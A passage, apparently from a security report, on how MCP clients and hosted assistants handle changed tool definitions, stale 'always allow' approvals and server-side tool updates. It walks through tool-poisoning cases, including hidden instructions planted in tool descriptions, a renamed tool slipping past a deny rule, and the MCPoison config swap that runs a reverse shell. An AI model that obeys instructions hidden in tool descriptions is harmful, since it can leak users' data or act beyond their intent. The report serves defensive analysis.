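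Caching the tool list delays the effect of a harmful change. If a server adds a hidden instruction to a tool's description at noon and the client doesn't fetch the list until the user restarts it the next morning, the model can't read the instruction before then. Someone might notice the attack in the meantime and take the server down. But caching would not have helped in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, because the malicious description arrived on the second launch, when a client like Cursor discards its old list.

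The same delay applies to repairs. Suppose the weather server's owner deletes the sentence "Check this before suggesting any outdoor plan" after discovering that it makes agents send users' locations far too often. A client with the old copy keeps giving the sentence to the model, possibly for days. The owner can't fix this by changing the server's code, because the sentence influences the model before any call reaches the server. Faults in the input schema are easier to contain. If the owner removes an argument that sends forecasts to an outside address, a client with the old copy may still offer the argument to the model, but the server can refuse any call that uses it.

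Some calls made from an old list fail. Wheelhouse warns customers that its updates sometimes change tool names and that their automations may stop working properly until they refresh. These failures are visible, so a client could respond by fetching the list again. It is worse when an old call still succeeds but does something different, because neither the user nor the model gets an error. This happened when GitHub's server changed its default for new repositories.

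Stale tool lists are common enough that MCProspero, a server maker, has designed a workaround. Its *RFC 001* (2026) describes a scheme for telling the model about changes without updating the client or the protocol. If new tools or arguments are available and old calls still work, the model mentions at a convenient moment that the user could reconnect. If old calls would break, the model stops and asks the user to reconnect. If only the guidance on how to use a tool has changed, the model adopts it without telling the user.

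MCProspero sorts changes by whether old calls still succeed, which is sensible for its aim of keeping agents working. This sorting would be a bad guide to safety, since the silent category includes new instructions to the model, which is what Invariant Labs' attack consisted of. The scheme also shows that an old tool list gives little protection against a hostile server. Once the model is in contact with the server, the server can send it new instructions by another route while the client's copy of the tool definition stays unchanged.

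## What an approval is attached to

After fetching a changed definition, a client decides whether the user's earlier "always allow" still applies by matching the approval key, the detail under which it saved the approval. In VS Code, Claude Code and Cursor, that key appears to be a name, based on their source code, documentation and users' reports. The name doesn't include the description or schema that the user agreed to, so the approval still applies after any change that keeps the same name.

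### Names as approval keys

Claude Code's rules are the best documented. Anthropic describes permission rules of the form `mcp__server__tool`, so a user can let the weather tool run without a prompt by adding an "allow" rule for `mcp__weather__get_weather`. The rule `mcp__weather__*` covers every tool from that server, and `mcp__github__get_*` covers the GitHub tools whose names start with "get_". An allow rule must name one server in full, and Claude Code ignores broader ones such as `mcp__*`. "Deny" rules, which block a tool, and "ask" rules, which force a prompt, can be that broad. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match even if a later rule is more specific.

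These allow rules don't limit a tool's arguments. When Claude Code loads a settings file, it skips any MCP rule with parentheses, which is where a condition on an argument would go. This means a user can't save a rule that allows get_weather only with a location. If the tool later gains an optional argument for a web address where the server also sends the forecast, the old rule allows calls that use it. A user can block a particular argument with a deny rule passed on the command line at startup, but someone first has to read the new schema to learn the argument's name.

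Whoever writes the configuration chooses the server name in the key, and the server's author chooses the tool name. Name matching tends to bring the approval prompt back for the wrong changes. An honest developer who renames a tool to make its purpose clearer loses the approval, while a hostile author can keep it by changing the rest of the definition and leaving the name alone.

The server's name is also weaker evidence of identity than it looks, because it refers to an entry in a configuration file, not to a publisher or an address. According to Anthropic's MCP reference, if a project and a user's settings both define a server called "github", Claude Code connects to the project's version. A user who had saved `mcp__github__*` for GitHub's own server would then presumably have approved the tools of the project's "github" server, once that server was allowed to start. Claude Code warns about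 two servers with the same name and different addresses, but the warning appears in the server list and the /mcp panel, which the user has to check.

The evidence for VS Code comes from Ameur and colleagues' reading of the source code. According to the product's security guide, an approval for "this Session" can remain effective when the user resumes the session, and closing the window doesn't withdraw it. So even this narrower-sounding choice can probably outlast a server update if the user returns to an old conversation.

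On macOS and Linux, VS Code also lets a user run a local server in a sandbox, and then approves the server's calls automatically. This handles one kind of widening better than a saved approval does, because the sandbox lets the server reach only the file paths and network domains that the user has listed. If a local weather server started sending forecasts to an arbitrary web address, the sandbox should block the connection regardless of what the tool's definition now permits.

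Cursor allowlists tools by name. In the forum post *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools*, a user explains that "Run" approves one call, while "Allowlist MCP Tool" approves the tool in every future chat. The user wanted a third option, an approval that would expire with the chat. That would also have limited how outdated an approval could become.

Cursor's command-line client saves approvals as plain text entries. The bug report *MCP tools in permissions allowlist are still prompting for approval every time* lists `Mcp(serial:read)` for one tool and `Mcp(serial:*)` for everything from a server called "serial". Neither entry includes a description, a schema or a fingerprint. The user reported that the entries had no effect. In *Mcp(...) allowlist entries are written but never matched*, another user found the same fault with exact names as well as wildcards, although entries for shell commands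 in the same file worked. A stale approval can't let a changed tool through while this fault exists, because no saved MCP approval works. But the second user's server had about 30 tools, and the only way that user found to stop the prompts was a setting called "Run Everything", which stays in effect even when tools change.

Names probably became the usual key because people can read them. Anthropic encourages teams to keep permission settings in version control, where a colleague can review a line such as `mcp__weather__get_weather` at a glance. A hash would mean nothing to that colleague, and someone would have to replace it after every update.

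### What happens to an approval when a tool changes

The table shows how five changes affect an approval under each of three possible approval keys. "Fingerprint" means a stored hash of a tool's name, description and input schema. An approval that "lapses" no longer matches, so the client returns to its default behavior, which may be to prompt the user. Outcomes marked "documented" come from a vendor's documentation. Those marked "inferred" follow from the matching rule, but no test in an end-user application has confirmed them.

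| Change | Approval by tool name | Approval of the whole server | Approval by fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description rewritten | Still applies (inferred) | Still applies (inferred) | Lapses (inferred) |
| Schema widened | Still applies (source code for VS Code 1.139.1; inferred for Claude Code and Cursor) | Still applies (inferred) | Lapses (inferred) |
| Tool renamed | An allow rule lapses, and a deny rule stops blocking the tool (inferred) | Still applies (documented for Claude Code, whose wildcard matches every tool) | Lapses (inferred) |
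| Tool added | Does not cover the new tool (inferred) | Covers the new tool (documented for Claude Code and GitLab) | Does not cover the new tool (inferred) |
| Launch command changed, same tool definitions | Still applies if the server's entry keeps its name (inferred) | Still applies if the server's entry keeps its name (inferred) | Still applies (inferred) |

The fingerprint results depend on what goes into the hash: a hash of the description alone, like mcp-scan's, misses a widened schema.

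Renaming a tool is more dangerous for a user who relies on a deny rule than for one who relies on individual allow rules, where the worst result is an unexpected prompt. Suppose a Claude Code user trusts a notes server with everything except deletion, and so allows `mcp__notes__*` and denies `mcp__notes__delete_note`. Claude Code checks deny rules first, so it blocks deletion. If a new release renames the tool to `remove_note`, the deny rule no longer matches it but the wildcard still does, so the agent can delete notes without asking.

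The user would probably get no warning. Claude Code normally reports at startup when a deny rule names an unknown tool, to catch typos. But Anthropic exempts names that contain an underscore, and every MCP tool name in Claude Code contains several. A user can avoid the problem by allowing the safe tools one at a time, so that a renamed tool matches no allow rule and triggers a prompt. Denying the whole server also works, as long as the server's name stays the same.

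If a deny rule covers a whole tool, Claude Code blocks calls to the tool and also removes it from the model's context, so its description never reaches the model. In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, a deny rule for the fact-of-the-day tool would probably have kept the harmful description from the model. If the server had also changed the tool's name, the rule would no longer have matched, and the new description could have reached the model.

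A tool's name can change without any action by the server's author. Claude Code gives tools a longer name when their server comes inside a plugin. For example, a query tool from a server called "database-tools" becomes `mcp__plugin_my-plugin_database-tools__query`. A hook is a user's own script that Claude Code runs before a tool call, and Anthropic warns that a hook written for the shorter name never fires for a plugin's server. Permission rules also need the full name, so if a team moved an existing server into a plugin, its old deny and allow rules would stop applying even though the tools were identical.

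Added tools are the main risk of server-wide approval. If the weather server adds a tool called `send_report`, a user with `mcp__weather__*` has already approved it. Partial wildcards are narrower, but they depend on the server's author following a naming convention. Someone who allows `mcp__github__get_*` presumably expects those tools only to read data, but the author could use the same prefix for a tool that sends data elsewhere.

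None of the three keys detects a new launch command if the replacement program publishes the same tools. Clients need a separate check for changes to the configuration that starts the server.

### The MCPoison flaw in Cursor

The clearest fix for a stale approval is Cursor's, which concerned the command that launches an MCP server. *CVE-2025-54136*, a Check Point Research report by Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), describes the flaw, which Check Point nicknamed MCPoison. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.) A Cursor project can include a configuration file that lists MCP servers, with a name, a command and the command's arguments for each. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry when it first appeared, but after that it checked only the entry's name.

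An attacker who could edit the file in a shared code repository would first add an entry with a harmless command, such as one that prints some text. After a colleague opened the project and accepted the prompt, the attacker would replace the command but keep the entry's name. In the researchers' demonstration, the replacement was a reverse shell, a program that connects to the attacker's machine and gives the attacker control of the victim's. Cursor ran it without a prompt every time the victim opened the project.

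Cursor's advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025), also covers an attacker who edits the file directly on the victim's computer. In either case, the attacker needed write access to a file the victim had already trusted. This limits who could carry out the attack, but still includes anyone who can get a change merged into a shared project. The flaw received a severity score of 7.2 out of 10.

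Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes didn't mention the vulnerability, so Charikov and colleagues tested the new version. They found that any edit to an MCP configuration, even adding a single space, now triggers a prompt and has no effect until the user approves it. Cursor apparently compares the configuration's text without judging whether a difference matters. This produces some pointless prompts, but it also means an attacker can't avoid the prompt by keeping an edit minor. Developers probably don't edit these entries often enough for the extra prompts to become a burden.

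The fix covers only the launch configuration, not the tool definitions that a server supplies. The check also misses a new release of a local server's package if the configuration entry doesn't pin a version. For example, VS Code's sample configuration starts a browser-control server using `npx` and `@microsoft/mcp-server-playwright`, without a version number.

Adding a version number to the entry would partly close this gap. An update would then require someone to edit the configuration, and Cursor 1.3 or later would show the user a prompt about the edit. But the prompt would be about a new version number, so the user would still have to find out whether and how the tools had changed. A version number also wouldn't help with a local program that downloads its tool definitions from elsewhere when it runs.

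### Trust in servers and trust in folders

Mindgard found in tests that Claude Code had the same weakness as Cursor, and Belt, in *MCP Config Swap*, found the cause in its code. When a user approved a project's server, Claude Code saved only the server's name. Belt approved a server called "helper", changed its command to a different script and started a new session. Version 2.1.63 ran the new script with the user's full privileges and without a prompt. Belt also confirmed the flaw in version 2.1.34. Claude Code has had many releases since, and neither Belt's test nor Mindgard's establishes what current versions do.

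Belt proposed saving a hash of the command, arguments, environment variables and address alongside the name, and asking for approval again when the hash no longer matches. That would stop the swapped script but not another attack on Belt's list, in which someone publishes a malicious version of a package that the command already names, because the hashed text would not change.

According to Belt, Anthropic gave much the same answer as it gave Mindgard, and argued that someone who can change a project's files already has significant trust within the project. This argument has some merit, because a person who can alter a repository can often run code on colleagues' machines anyway, by changing a build script or a test. But Claude Code asks about each project server separately and shows the command in the prompt, so a user who accepts it has good reason to think that the approval is for that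 command. If trusting the folder covered any later command, the separate question about the server would seem to serve no purpose.

According to Anthropic's reference, Claude Code ignores server approvals in a newly downloaded repository's shared settings until the user trusts the folder, so the repository can't approve its own servers. In non-interactive runs, however, Claude Code can't show the approval prompt and loads the project's servers without it. An automated job that starts this way has no initial approval to renew when the server's configuration changes.

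VS Code's documentation gives two accounts of what happens after a configuration change. According to the page on managing servers, which seems to be the older text, users must confirm trust again unless they start the server directly from the configuration file. The security guide instead states that servers configured in a trusted project folder can start without a separate prompt, and it mentions separate prompts only for servers from other sources.

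If the security guide describes current behaviour, VS Code may apply a colleague's edit to a trusted project's server configuration without asking the user, much as the versions of Claude Code that Belt tested did. The prompt after a configuration change would then mainly protect the servers in a user's own profile. Mindgard cited VS Code as proof that asking again is practical, but that example may no longer hold for project files. Cursor is still an example, at least in version 1.3, which Check Point tested.

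Zed also attaches trust to the project folder. It opens every new folder in a restricted mode, because the folder's settings may start MCP servers, and lets the user decide whether to trust the folder. The user is not asked about each server, but the decision then depends on their view of the whole project, which may have little to do with any one server.

### How often there is an approval to go stale

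Of the 41 open-source products that Yao and colleagues traced, 32 have no approval step by default, and so no standing approval that could go stale. Qwen Code, one of the other nine, began as a copy of Gemini CLI but replaced the approval prompt with a language model that judges each call. It therefore has no saved approval to go stale either, but Yao and colleagues did not run it to see whether it would object to a changed tool.

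Closed-source applications appear more likely to ask a person before calling a destructive tool, such as one that can delete data or send messages. Yao and colleagues paired each application with a sample of destructive tools and calculated the share of pairs in which nothing would ask a person before the call. The share was 60.7% for the 25 open-source applications. It fell to 47.5% when they added seven closed-source applications (Claude Code, Claude Desktop, Cursor, Junie, Kiro, LM Studio and Devin Desktop), which they assessed from documentation. If all seven asked before every such call, the share would have fallen to 47.4%, so the researchers must have judged that practically all of them ask by default.

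Stale approvals are therefore probably concentrated in a fairly small group of products, including some of the best known. Users of these products also have the most reason to click "always allow", because they are the ones who see the prompts.

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, studied a much larger group, 1,723 MCP applications from GitHub with at least ten stars each. They had a language model classify each application from its most relevant source files. Of the 1,714 they could classify on this point, 638 (37.2%) had a step that stops a tool call until the user approves it. The researchers checked the model's labels for 30 randomly chosen applications and found that 96.5% were correct across all the study's questions.

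The 37.2% figure is close to the share of Yao and colleagues' 25 applications that ask under a fixed rule, which is eight, or 32%. But Majeed and colleagues counted an application if its code contained an approval step, while Yao and colleagues followed what happens in a fresh installation. The desktop application 5ire appears in both studies. Majeed and colleagues use it as an example of an application that lets the user allow a tool always, never or once, while Yao and colleagues report that it has no approval step by default. Most likely, 5ire has the feature but leaves it off until the user changes a setting, although the researchers may also have read different versions. If many applications are like this, fewer than 37.2% ask users who haven't changed any settings.

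However, counting prompts leaves out a more common kind of lasting permission. Majeed and colleagues found that 77.2% of applications have a list or switch that controls which servers or tools are active. Once the user turns a tool on, it runs without further prompts unless the application also has an approval step. The most common combination, in 40.0% of applications, was such a control with activity logs but no approval step. AstrBot, for example, has a single on/off switch for each server.

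A switch like this works much like a standing approval when a tool changes later. The user looked at a server and turned it on, and that decision stays in force while the server's tools change. AstrBot's switch covers the whole server, so it presumably also covers tools the server adds later. The comparison fails where an application turns servers on by default, because the user made no decision that could become outdated. And 20.0% of the applications had neither a list nor an approval step.

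Both studies describe what the software makes possible, but neither measured how many people have saved an approval or how long they keep it. Both also give an application with a few dozen users the same weight as one with millions.

### What a prompt shows about a changed tool

Some users confirm every call instead of saving an approval. Whether they can notice a changed tool depends on what the prompt displays, and there is little evidence about this. In the tests of named clients, the only dialog recorded as displaying a tool's new description was Cline's, in the *CodeGuard* experiment. Huang and colleagues' visibility ratings covered only a call's arguments.

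Vendors' guidance focuses on the call itself. VS Code tells users to check the actual inputs, such as commands, paths, web addresses and accounts, and not to rely only on the agent's explanation. Anthropic says Claude Code's prompt shows what Claude is about to do. Its example is a shell command with a short note on the command's purpose, not a description published by a server. For VS Code, Claude Code and Cursor, the safest assumption is that the user sees a tool's name and arguments but not its current description.

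Such a prompt can reveal a widened schema, but it looks the same as before until the model uses the new part. If the weather tool gains an argument for a web address and the model fills it in, the address should appear among the arguments unless the dialog cuts it off.

Anthropic applies a stricter standard to saved approvals in Claude Code, which offers "don't ask again" only when the prompt can show everything that the choice would allow. This standard works for a shell command such as `npm test *`, because the user can read the pattern that Claude Code will save. It is harder to apply to an MCP tool, because the server can later replace the code and schema behind the tool's name, and the prompt can't show those future changes.

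An organisation can stop Claude Code from relying on saved approvals for the connectors that its members use through claude.ai. If it sets a connector's tool to "ask" and the setting reaches Claude Code, a user's allow rules for that tool have no effect. Claude Code then prompts on every call, even in modes that normally skip prompts. In a mode that never prompts, it refuses the call.

Even a prompt on every call would not reveal the weather server's added sentence about outdoor plans. If the user asks for ideas for a day out in New York, the prompt shows get_weather and "New York", as it would have before the change. The user can see that the agent is about to check the weather, but not that the server's author told it to.

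## Hosted assistants: reviewed snapshots and live tool lists

Providers of hosted assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot can check a changed tool definition before any user's model reads it, or let a company's administrator check it. This means users don't have to spot a rewritten description themselves. The evidence on these services comes from documentation and staff replies, not tests, so it shows how the companies intend the services to work.

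### ChatGPT workspaces

A ChatGPT workspace is an organisation's shared account on a Business, Enterprise or Edu plan. OpenAI's *Connecting custom MCP servers in ChatGPT*, a help page last updated around late October 2026, explains how a workspace adds a custom MCP server. An administrator enters the server's address, accepts a risk warning and reviews the tools ChatGPT finds. On Enterprise and Edu plans, an authorised developer can do this too. They can then test the tools privately, but only an administrator or owner can publish the connection to the whole workspace. On those two plans, the person publishing also chooses which tools to switch on and which groups may use them.

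When an administrator first approves the connection, ChatGPT stores what OpenAI calls a "frozen" snapshot of the server's tools and inputs. If the server's developer later changes a tool, the workspace keeps the old definition until an administrator presses Refresh, reviews the update and publishes it. On Enterprise and Edu plans, new tools are switched off by default, and changes to existing tools appear as a diff of the old and new versions. OpenAI doesn't promise either feature to Business customers on its help page; they can refresh the list but have fewer controls.

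Suppose a company on an Enterprise plan has approved the weather server, and the server's owner then adds an optional web address argument to get_weather and a new tool called send_report. The workspace's model still gets the one-argument version of get_weather, and its calls still work because the server accepts the old form. After a refresh, the administrator should see the extra argument in the diff and send_report switched off. None of the desktop and coding clients covered so far has a documented step that shows a person what changed before the model receives it.

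It is less clear whether the snapshot includes all the text the model reads. It probably includes tool descriptions, because Refresh fetches updates to tool definitions. But a server can also publish general instructions on how its tools work together, which ChatGPT has read since May 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*. The help page doesn't mention these instructions. If the snapshot leaves them out, a server could give the model new instructions without changing any tool.

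Calls can fail when the live server no longer matches the snapshot, for example after the server renames an argument. An administrator then has to refresh the tools. OpenAI says that the error message doesn't prompt the user to update and that ChatGPT doesn't alert administrators when an app needs review.

In *MCP App updates / notification*, a developer posting as Shay-NoodleSeed reported that existing users had to reconnect the developer's app after each new version but were not notified. The app "simply stops working", and many users assumed it was broken. A staff member called this a known limitation and cited the frozen snapshot.

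A failed call gives someone a reason to investigate. But if the server's owner only removes a harmful sentence from a description, every call still works, and the workspace could keep the old sentence indefinitely.

A person who connects a custom server directly, without publishing it to a workspace, also has to refresh it by hand. As of 9 November 2026, OpenAI's *Connect and test your plugin* tells developers to press Refresh after changing a tool, confirm that the new definition has arrived, and start a new conversation. It does not describe a diff or second approval at that point.

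ChatGPT's permission prompts are separate from the snapshot. According to the *Plugin UI changelog*, since June 2026 users have been able to set connected apps to prompt them always, before making changes, or only before important changes. Personal accounts can set this for each app, while administrators control the defaults in a Business or Enterprise workspace. These settings are based on the type of action, and OpenAI's documentation doesn't describe a changed tool definition as a reason to prompt again. A user who has chosen prompts only for important changes may therefore see none when the model first uses a tool's new argument.

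### ChatGPT's public plugins

A plugin in ChatGPT's public directory can include an MCP server, written instructions for particular tasks, or both. OpenAI reviews plugins on behalf of everyone who might install them, and its rules for updating their tools have changed several times.

The original ChatGPT plugins, which predated MCP, updated live. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in the forum thread *Process for updating plugins*, every request made ChatGPT fetch the plugin's latest API specification, the file describing its functions. Developers had to resubmit only the manifest, a separate file.

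For apps built on MCP, by contrast, OpenAI locked tool names, signatures and descriptions at publication for safety, according to a developer guideline quoted in *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*. In 2026, a staff member explained in *Clarification on MCP Server URL and Versioning During ChatGPT App Update Submission* that OpenAI locked the server's response to tools/list at submission but still sent tool calls to the live server.

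The lock applied even to small edits. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez had changed one tool description after publication and found that reconnecting and reinstalling the plugin made no difference. Staff replied that this was expected, and that the developer had to create a new draft version, scan the server again, submit the draft for review and publish it after approval. They gave similar advice about small schema changes in *Questions About MCP Server Changes and ChatGPT App Re-submission*. A developer in the *Clarification* thread waited about two weeks for a review, during a surge in submissions that staff said they were still hiring or adding resources to handle.

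OpenAI at first also stored and locked widgets, the small interfaces that some apps display inside the conversation. It had stopped locking them by mid-May 2026, as its *Widget updates no longer require an update submission* announced. Developers could then change what users saw in a widget without a new review, but they still couldn't change the tool descriptions that the model read without one.

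The rule for tool definitions changed between 31 August and 9 November 2026. OpenAI's *Submit plugins*, as of 19 August, and *Plugins*, its full developer documentation, as of 31 August, both required a new scan, review and publication to change a snapshot. By 9 November, *Connect and test your plugin* stated that published plugins used "continuous review" for tool updates. The change may have come with the redesigned submission process that OpenAI announced at DevDay in late September, but 杨's (2026) news report, *OpenAI ChatGPT 插件扩展升级*, mentions only clearer feedback for developers, not a new rule for tools.

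Under continuous review, OpenAI scans each published plugin's server daily, and developers can request an extra scan after making a change, according to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*. The scan compares the server's current tools with the published definitions, including their descriptions, schemas and annotations, according to OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements*. If the scan finds that the server has removed a tool, ChatGPT immediately removes it too. A new tool must pass automated checks before users get it. A changed tool keeps its old definition until the new one passes, then switches automatically.

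OpenAI's example is a notes plugin whose developer adds create_note, gives search a new "folder" argument and deletes archive_note. The next scan removes archive_note at once. If create_note passes the checks but the change to search doesn't, users get create_note and keep the old version of search. An unfinished check doesn't count as a pass, even if it has found no problems.

OpenAI's documentation doesn't list the individual checks, but they cover the tool definitions, some related security and interface settings, and the server's general instructions. OpenAI lets developers appeal findings about annotations, so at least some checks test whether annotations are correct. This matters because a tool wrongly labelled as read-only might not trigger an approval prompt.

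The checks might also look for violations of OpenAI's published plugin standards. These prohibit descriptions that recommend using a tool more broadly than the user intends. The weather server's "Check this before suggesting any outdoor plan" would arguably break this rule. The standards also ban text that manipulates how the model uses other plugins' tools, as the hidden instructions did in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration. An optional argument for sending the forecast to a web address is harder to judge. OpenAI requires a tool to make clear when it sends data elsewhere, so an honestly described argument might pass, even though some users would not want it.

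A plugin's first version gets more human attention than its later tool updates. Before publication, the developer of a plugin with an MCP server must supply five test cases in which the plugin should work, three in which it should refuse or hold back, and a video. Later changes to the tools go live after automated checks alone. If the checks hold a change, the developer can appeal to the review team. A dishonest developer could therefore submit a harmless plugin for review and later try to get a harmful change past the automated checks. OpenAI doesn't describe notifying users when a tool they already use changes.

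### Claude connectors

Anthropic lets the owner of a connector in its public directory change the connector's tools by deploying the change to their server, without resubmitting anything. However, a reviewer must approve edits to the directory listing, including the tool names it displays, so the page could show an old set of tools while the server offers a new one.

Anthropic is stricter about changes to Claude plugins, which are packages of files, than about changes to connectors. When a developer changes a listed plugin's files, the directory repeats the validation and security scan from the first submission. If the new version fails or awaits review, the directory keeps offering the last published one. Anthropic's guide describes no such scan for changes to a connector's tools, although the model reads the tools' descriptions too.

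The guide also doesn't say when Claude fetches the changed tools. Wheelhouse tells users to refresh a connector by hand, and Zapier estimates a few hours for Claude Desktop, which suggests that the change may not arrive immediately. But neither Anthropic nor an administrator has to approve the change first.

If a provider moves its directory listing to a new address, Anthropic says existing connections keep using the old one. To switch, users must remove the connector, add it again and sign in again. OpenAI's review requirements say that a developer who moves a server to a different domain must submit a new plugin. Both companies require a new decision when the address changes, but in Claude's case the owner of the existing address can replace every tool without one.

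Organisations can limit what connectors do, whatever tools the server publishes. Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities* describes the settings "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked". On Team and Enterprise plans, an owner can apply them to a single tool or to a category, such as read-only tools or tools that write and delete. Users can't override the owner's restrictions.

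Enterprise customers can also set permissions for each role. According to Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans*, an administrator can choose one permission level for a whole connector or select "Custom" and set each tool separately. For example, an administrator could set a role's access to search_issues in the project tracker Jira to "Needs approval" and to every other Jira tool to "Blocked".

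Neither page explains what happens to these settings when a server changes or adds a tool. A connector-wide level applies to "every tool on the connector", which suggests that it includes tools added later. Anthropic says that the "All connectors" setting includes connectors added later, but doesn't say the same about tools. Under "Custom", a new Jira tool might be blocked, need approval or run freely. It is also unclear whether a blocked tool would stay blocked if the server renamed it.

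How Claude assigns new tools to categories is also undocumented. If it does so automatically, it presumably relies on the server's own annotations. A server might then get a tool that deletes data into an "Always allow" category by labelling it read-only.

"Needs approval" is the safest of the three settings for a tool that people still want to use. Members whose role has this level can choose only "Ask" or "Never", so they can't create a standing approval that would still apply after the tool changes. However, they see a prompt when the tool is called, not when its description changes. "Blocked" probably also hides the description from the model, since Anthropic says Claude sees only the tools that the role grants.

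New roles start with "Needs approval" on every connector. But when Anthropic first turns on connector permissions for an organisation, it gives existing custom roles "Always allow" on every connector so nobody loses access. The organisation-wide settings still apply, but an administrator who wants approval prompts for existing roles has to add them. If a member has several roles, the most permissive one applies.

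Anthropic does have a stated rule for added tools in Claude Managed Agents, a service for developers who build their own agents. Tools from MCP servers need approval by default, which Anthropic says is meant to keep newly added tools from running without it. The service's built-in tools run without approval by default. A developer can switch a trusted MCP server to automatic approval, but then any tools the server adds later will also run without approval.

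### Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft, like OpenAI with its public plugins, is moving from fixed tool lists to automatically checked updates. Organisations can use agents for particular jobs in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Until now, a developer who connected such an agent to an MCP server had to copy the server's tool list into the agent's package. Even if only a description was reworded, the developer had to resubmit the agent and have it validated and published again, which Microsoft says takes days to weeks.

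With "dynamic tool discovery", Copilot fetches the tools from the server in each session and compares them with the last known set. It runs new and changed tools through two kinds of automated classifier and makes available the ones that pass. One kind of classifier looks for breaches of Microsoft's responsible AI rules, and the other looks for prompt injection, meaning text planted to make a model follow someone else's instructions. Microsoft's undated documentation says Copilot blocks changes that fail, but doesn't say whether it then keeps the old definition or removes the tool.

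The feature is coming first to agents that Microsoft publishes, and later to agents from other companies and those that organisations build for themselves. Because Microsoft initially controls the agent through which any change reaches users, the early stage should be less risky than a directory open to outside developers.

Administrators have less control over individual changes than in a ChatGPT workspace. They can see from a banner on an agent's details page that its tools may change, but they can't turn off dynamic discovery separately. They can only block the agent or restrict who can use it. Microsoft records interactions with these agents in its audit log but doesn't document that the log includes old and new tool definitions. An administrator investigating an incident might therefore find the conversation but not the tool description that influenced it.

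Microsoft claims its checks "guarantee" the same assurances as a review at publication. This claim is too strong, because a classifier could miss a mildly worded change such as the weather server's sentence about outdoor plans. Microsoft gives no figures for how many harmful changes its classifiers catch.

### Choosing between a snapshot and a live list

The services differ mainly in who examines a change before the model receives it.

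| Service | Who or what checks a changed tool | When the model gets the change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT workspace, custom server (October 2026) | An administrator | After the administrator refreshes and publishes |
| ChatGPT public plugin (31 August 2026) | OpenAI's review | After approval and publication by the developer |
| ChatGPT public plugin (9 November 2026) | Automated checks | After a scan and a pass |
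| Claude directory connector (undated) | No check documented | When Claude next fetches the list; timing undocumented |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, fixed list (undated) | Validation at publication | After the developer republishes the agent |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, dynamic discovery (undated) | Automated classifiers | At run time, after a pass |

A reviewed snapshot would probably have stopped Invariant Labs' WhatsApp attack. In a ChatGPT workspace, the rewritten description would not have reached the model until an administrator published it, and the administrator could have noticed the new instructions in the diff. With an unchecked live list, the model would have received them at the next fetch.

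But a snapshot fixes only the definition, while calls still go to the live server. The weather server's owner could start selling every location it receives without changing the definition. The owner could also put instructions for the model in the tool's results, though they would reach the model only after it called the tool. Under OpenAI's review requirements, a developer can change live results without a new scan or review, as long as the published definition is still accurate.

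Corrections reach users sooner with a live list. A Claude user gets a corrected description at the next fetch, while the user of a public ChatGPT plugin may wait a day for the scan and then for the checks. In a ChatGPT workspace, the correction doesn't take effect until an administrator acts, and the administrator doesn't know it exists. Until then, the workspace's copy is as outdated as one of Cursor's unintended stale copies, although someone has reviewed it once.

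OpenAI could shorten that wait without giving up the administrator's review. It already compares public plugins with their servers every day. If it did the same for workspace servers and told the administrator about any difference, the snapshot would go stale only if the administrator ignored the message. The more often connectors changed, the more administrators would have to read.

OpenAI immediately removes deleted tools from public plugins, a practice also worth copying. Removing a tool can interrupt someone's work, but it gives the model no new text to follow and no new way to send data, so there is little reason to delay it for the checks that an addition goes through.

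Snapshots also make more work for honest developers, who have to keep the old definitions working while new ones await review. OpenAI staff said in the *Clarification* thread that teams often kept old tools available for two or three submitted versions. One developer in *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission* asked whether this meant running several versions of the whole server interface at once. Continuous review shortens the period when old and new definitions must both work but doesn't eliminate it, because the server's new code is live before the first scan.

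A single snapshot also works poorly for servers that give different users different tools. Microsoft's dynamic discovery lets a server tailor its tool list to the user's role or subscription, which a fixed list can't do. An administrator reviewing such a server might see only the tools for their own account. To review the rest, they would need every version of the list, or the server would have to publish one complete list and refuse calls that a user isn't allowed to make.

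## Agent frameworks and SDKs

A company that builds its own agent usually starts from an SDK or an agent framework. An MCP SDK handles the messages between an application and a server, and a framework also runs the agent's loop of model requests and tool calls. These libraries have no user interface, so users see a dialog about a changed tool only if the developer builds one. The developer also decides which tools can run without the user's approval. Users may not know that the application depends on an outside server.

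### From the notification to the model

Suppose the weather server adds an optional web address argument to get_weather while an application that uses MCP's TypeScript SDK is running. To react, the application needs a handler, a function that runs when a particular kind of message arrives. A minimal one might look like this, where `agent.tools` stands for wherever the application keeps the model's tools:

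```ts
client.setNotificationHandler('notifications/tools/list_changed', async () => {
  const latest = await client.listTools();
  agent.tools = latest.tools;
});
await client.listen({ toolsListChanged: true });
```

The last line asks the server for notifications. When one arrives, the handler fetches the tool list and passes it to the agent, and the next request to the model includes the new argument. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK*, each tool's name, description and input schema fit directly into the format that model providers accept, so the developer has no reason to look at them before passing them on. The developer would have to write code between the fetch and the assignment to compare the old and new definitions.

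The example handler in Model Context Protocol's *Subscribe to changes*, a guide to version 2 of the SDK, fetches the tool list and prints the number of tools. For the weather server, that number would be the same as before, because the server changed a tool without adding one.

The notification has no effect on an application without a handler, as Ameur and colleagues saw in their runs. Even an application with a handler may never receive it. The server's reply to `listen` lists the kinds of notification the server will send, and tool changes are left out if the server has not declared that it announces them. A developer who doesn't check that reply could wait indefinitely for a notification.

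The TypeScript SDK also has a `listChanged` option that opens the stream, fetches the list after each notification and passes the result to a function the developer supplies. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP TypeScript SDK (V2)*, the option fetches automatically by default, with a default "debounce" time of 300 milliseconds so that a burst of notifications leads to one fetch. This addresses the concern on Cursor's forum about servers that change their tools often. But the developer's function receives only the new list, with nothing to show which tools changed. If the function simply passes that list to the agent, the option makes silent loading easier.

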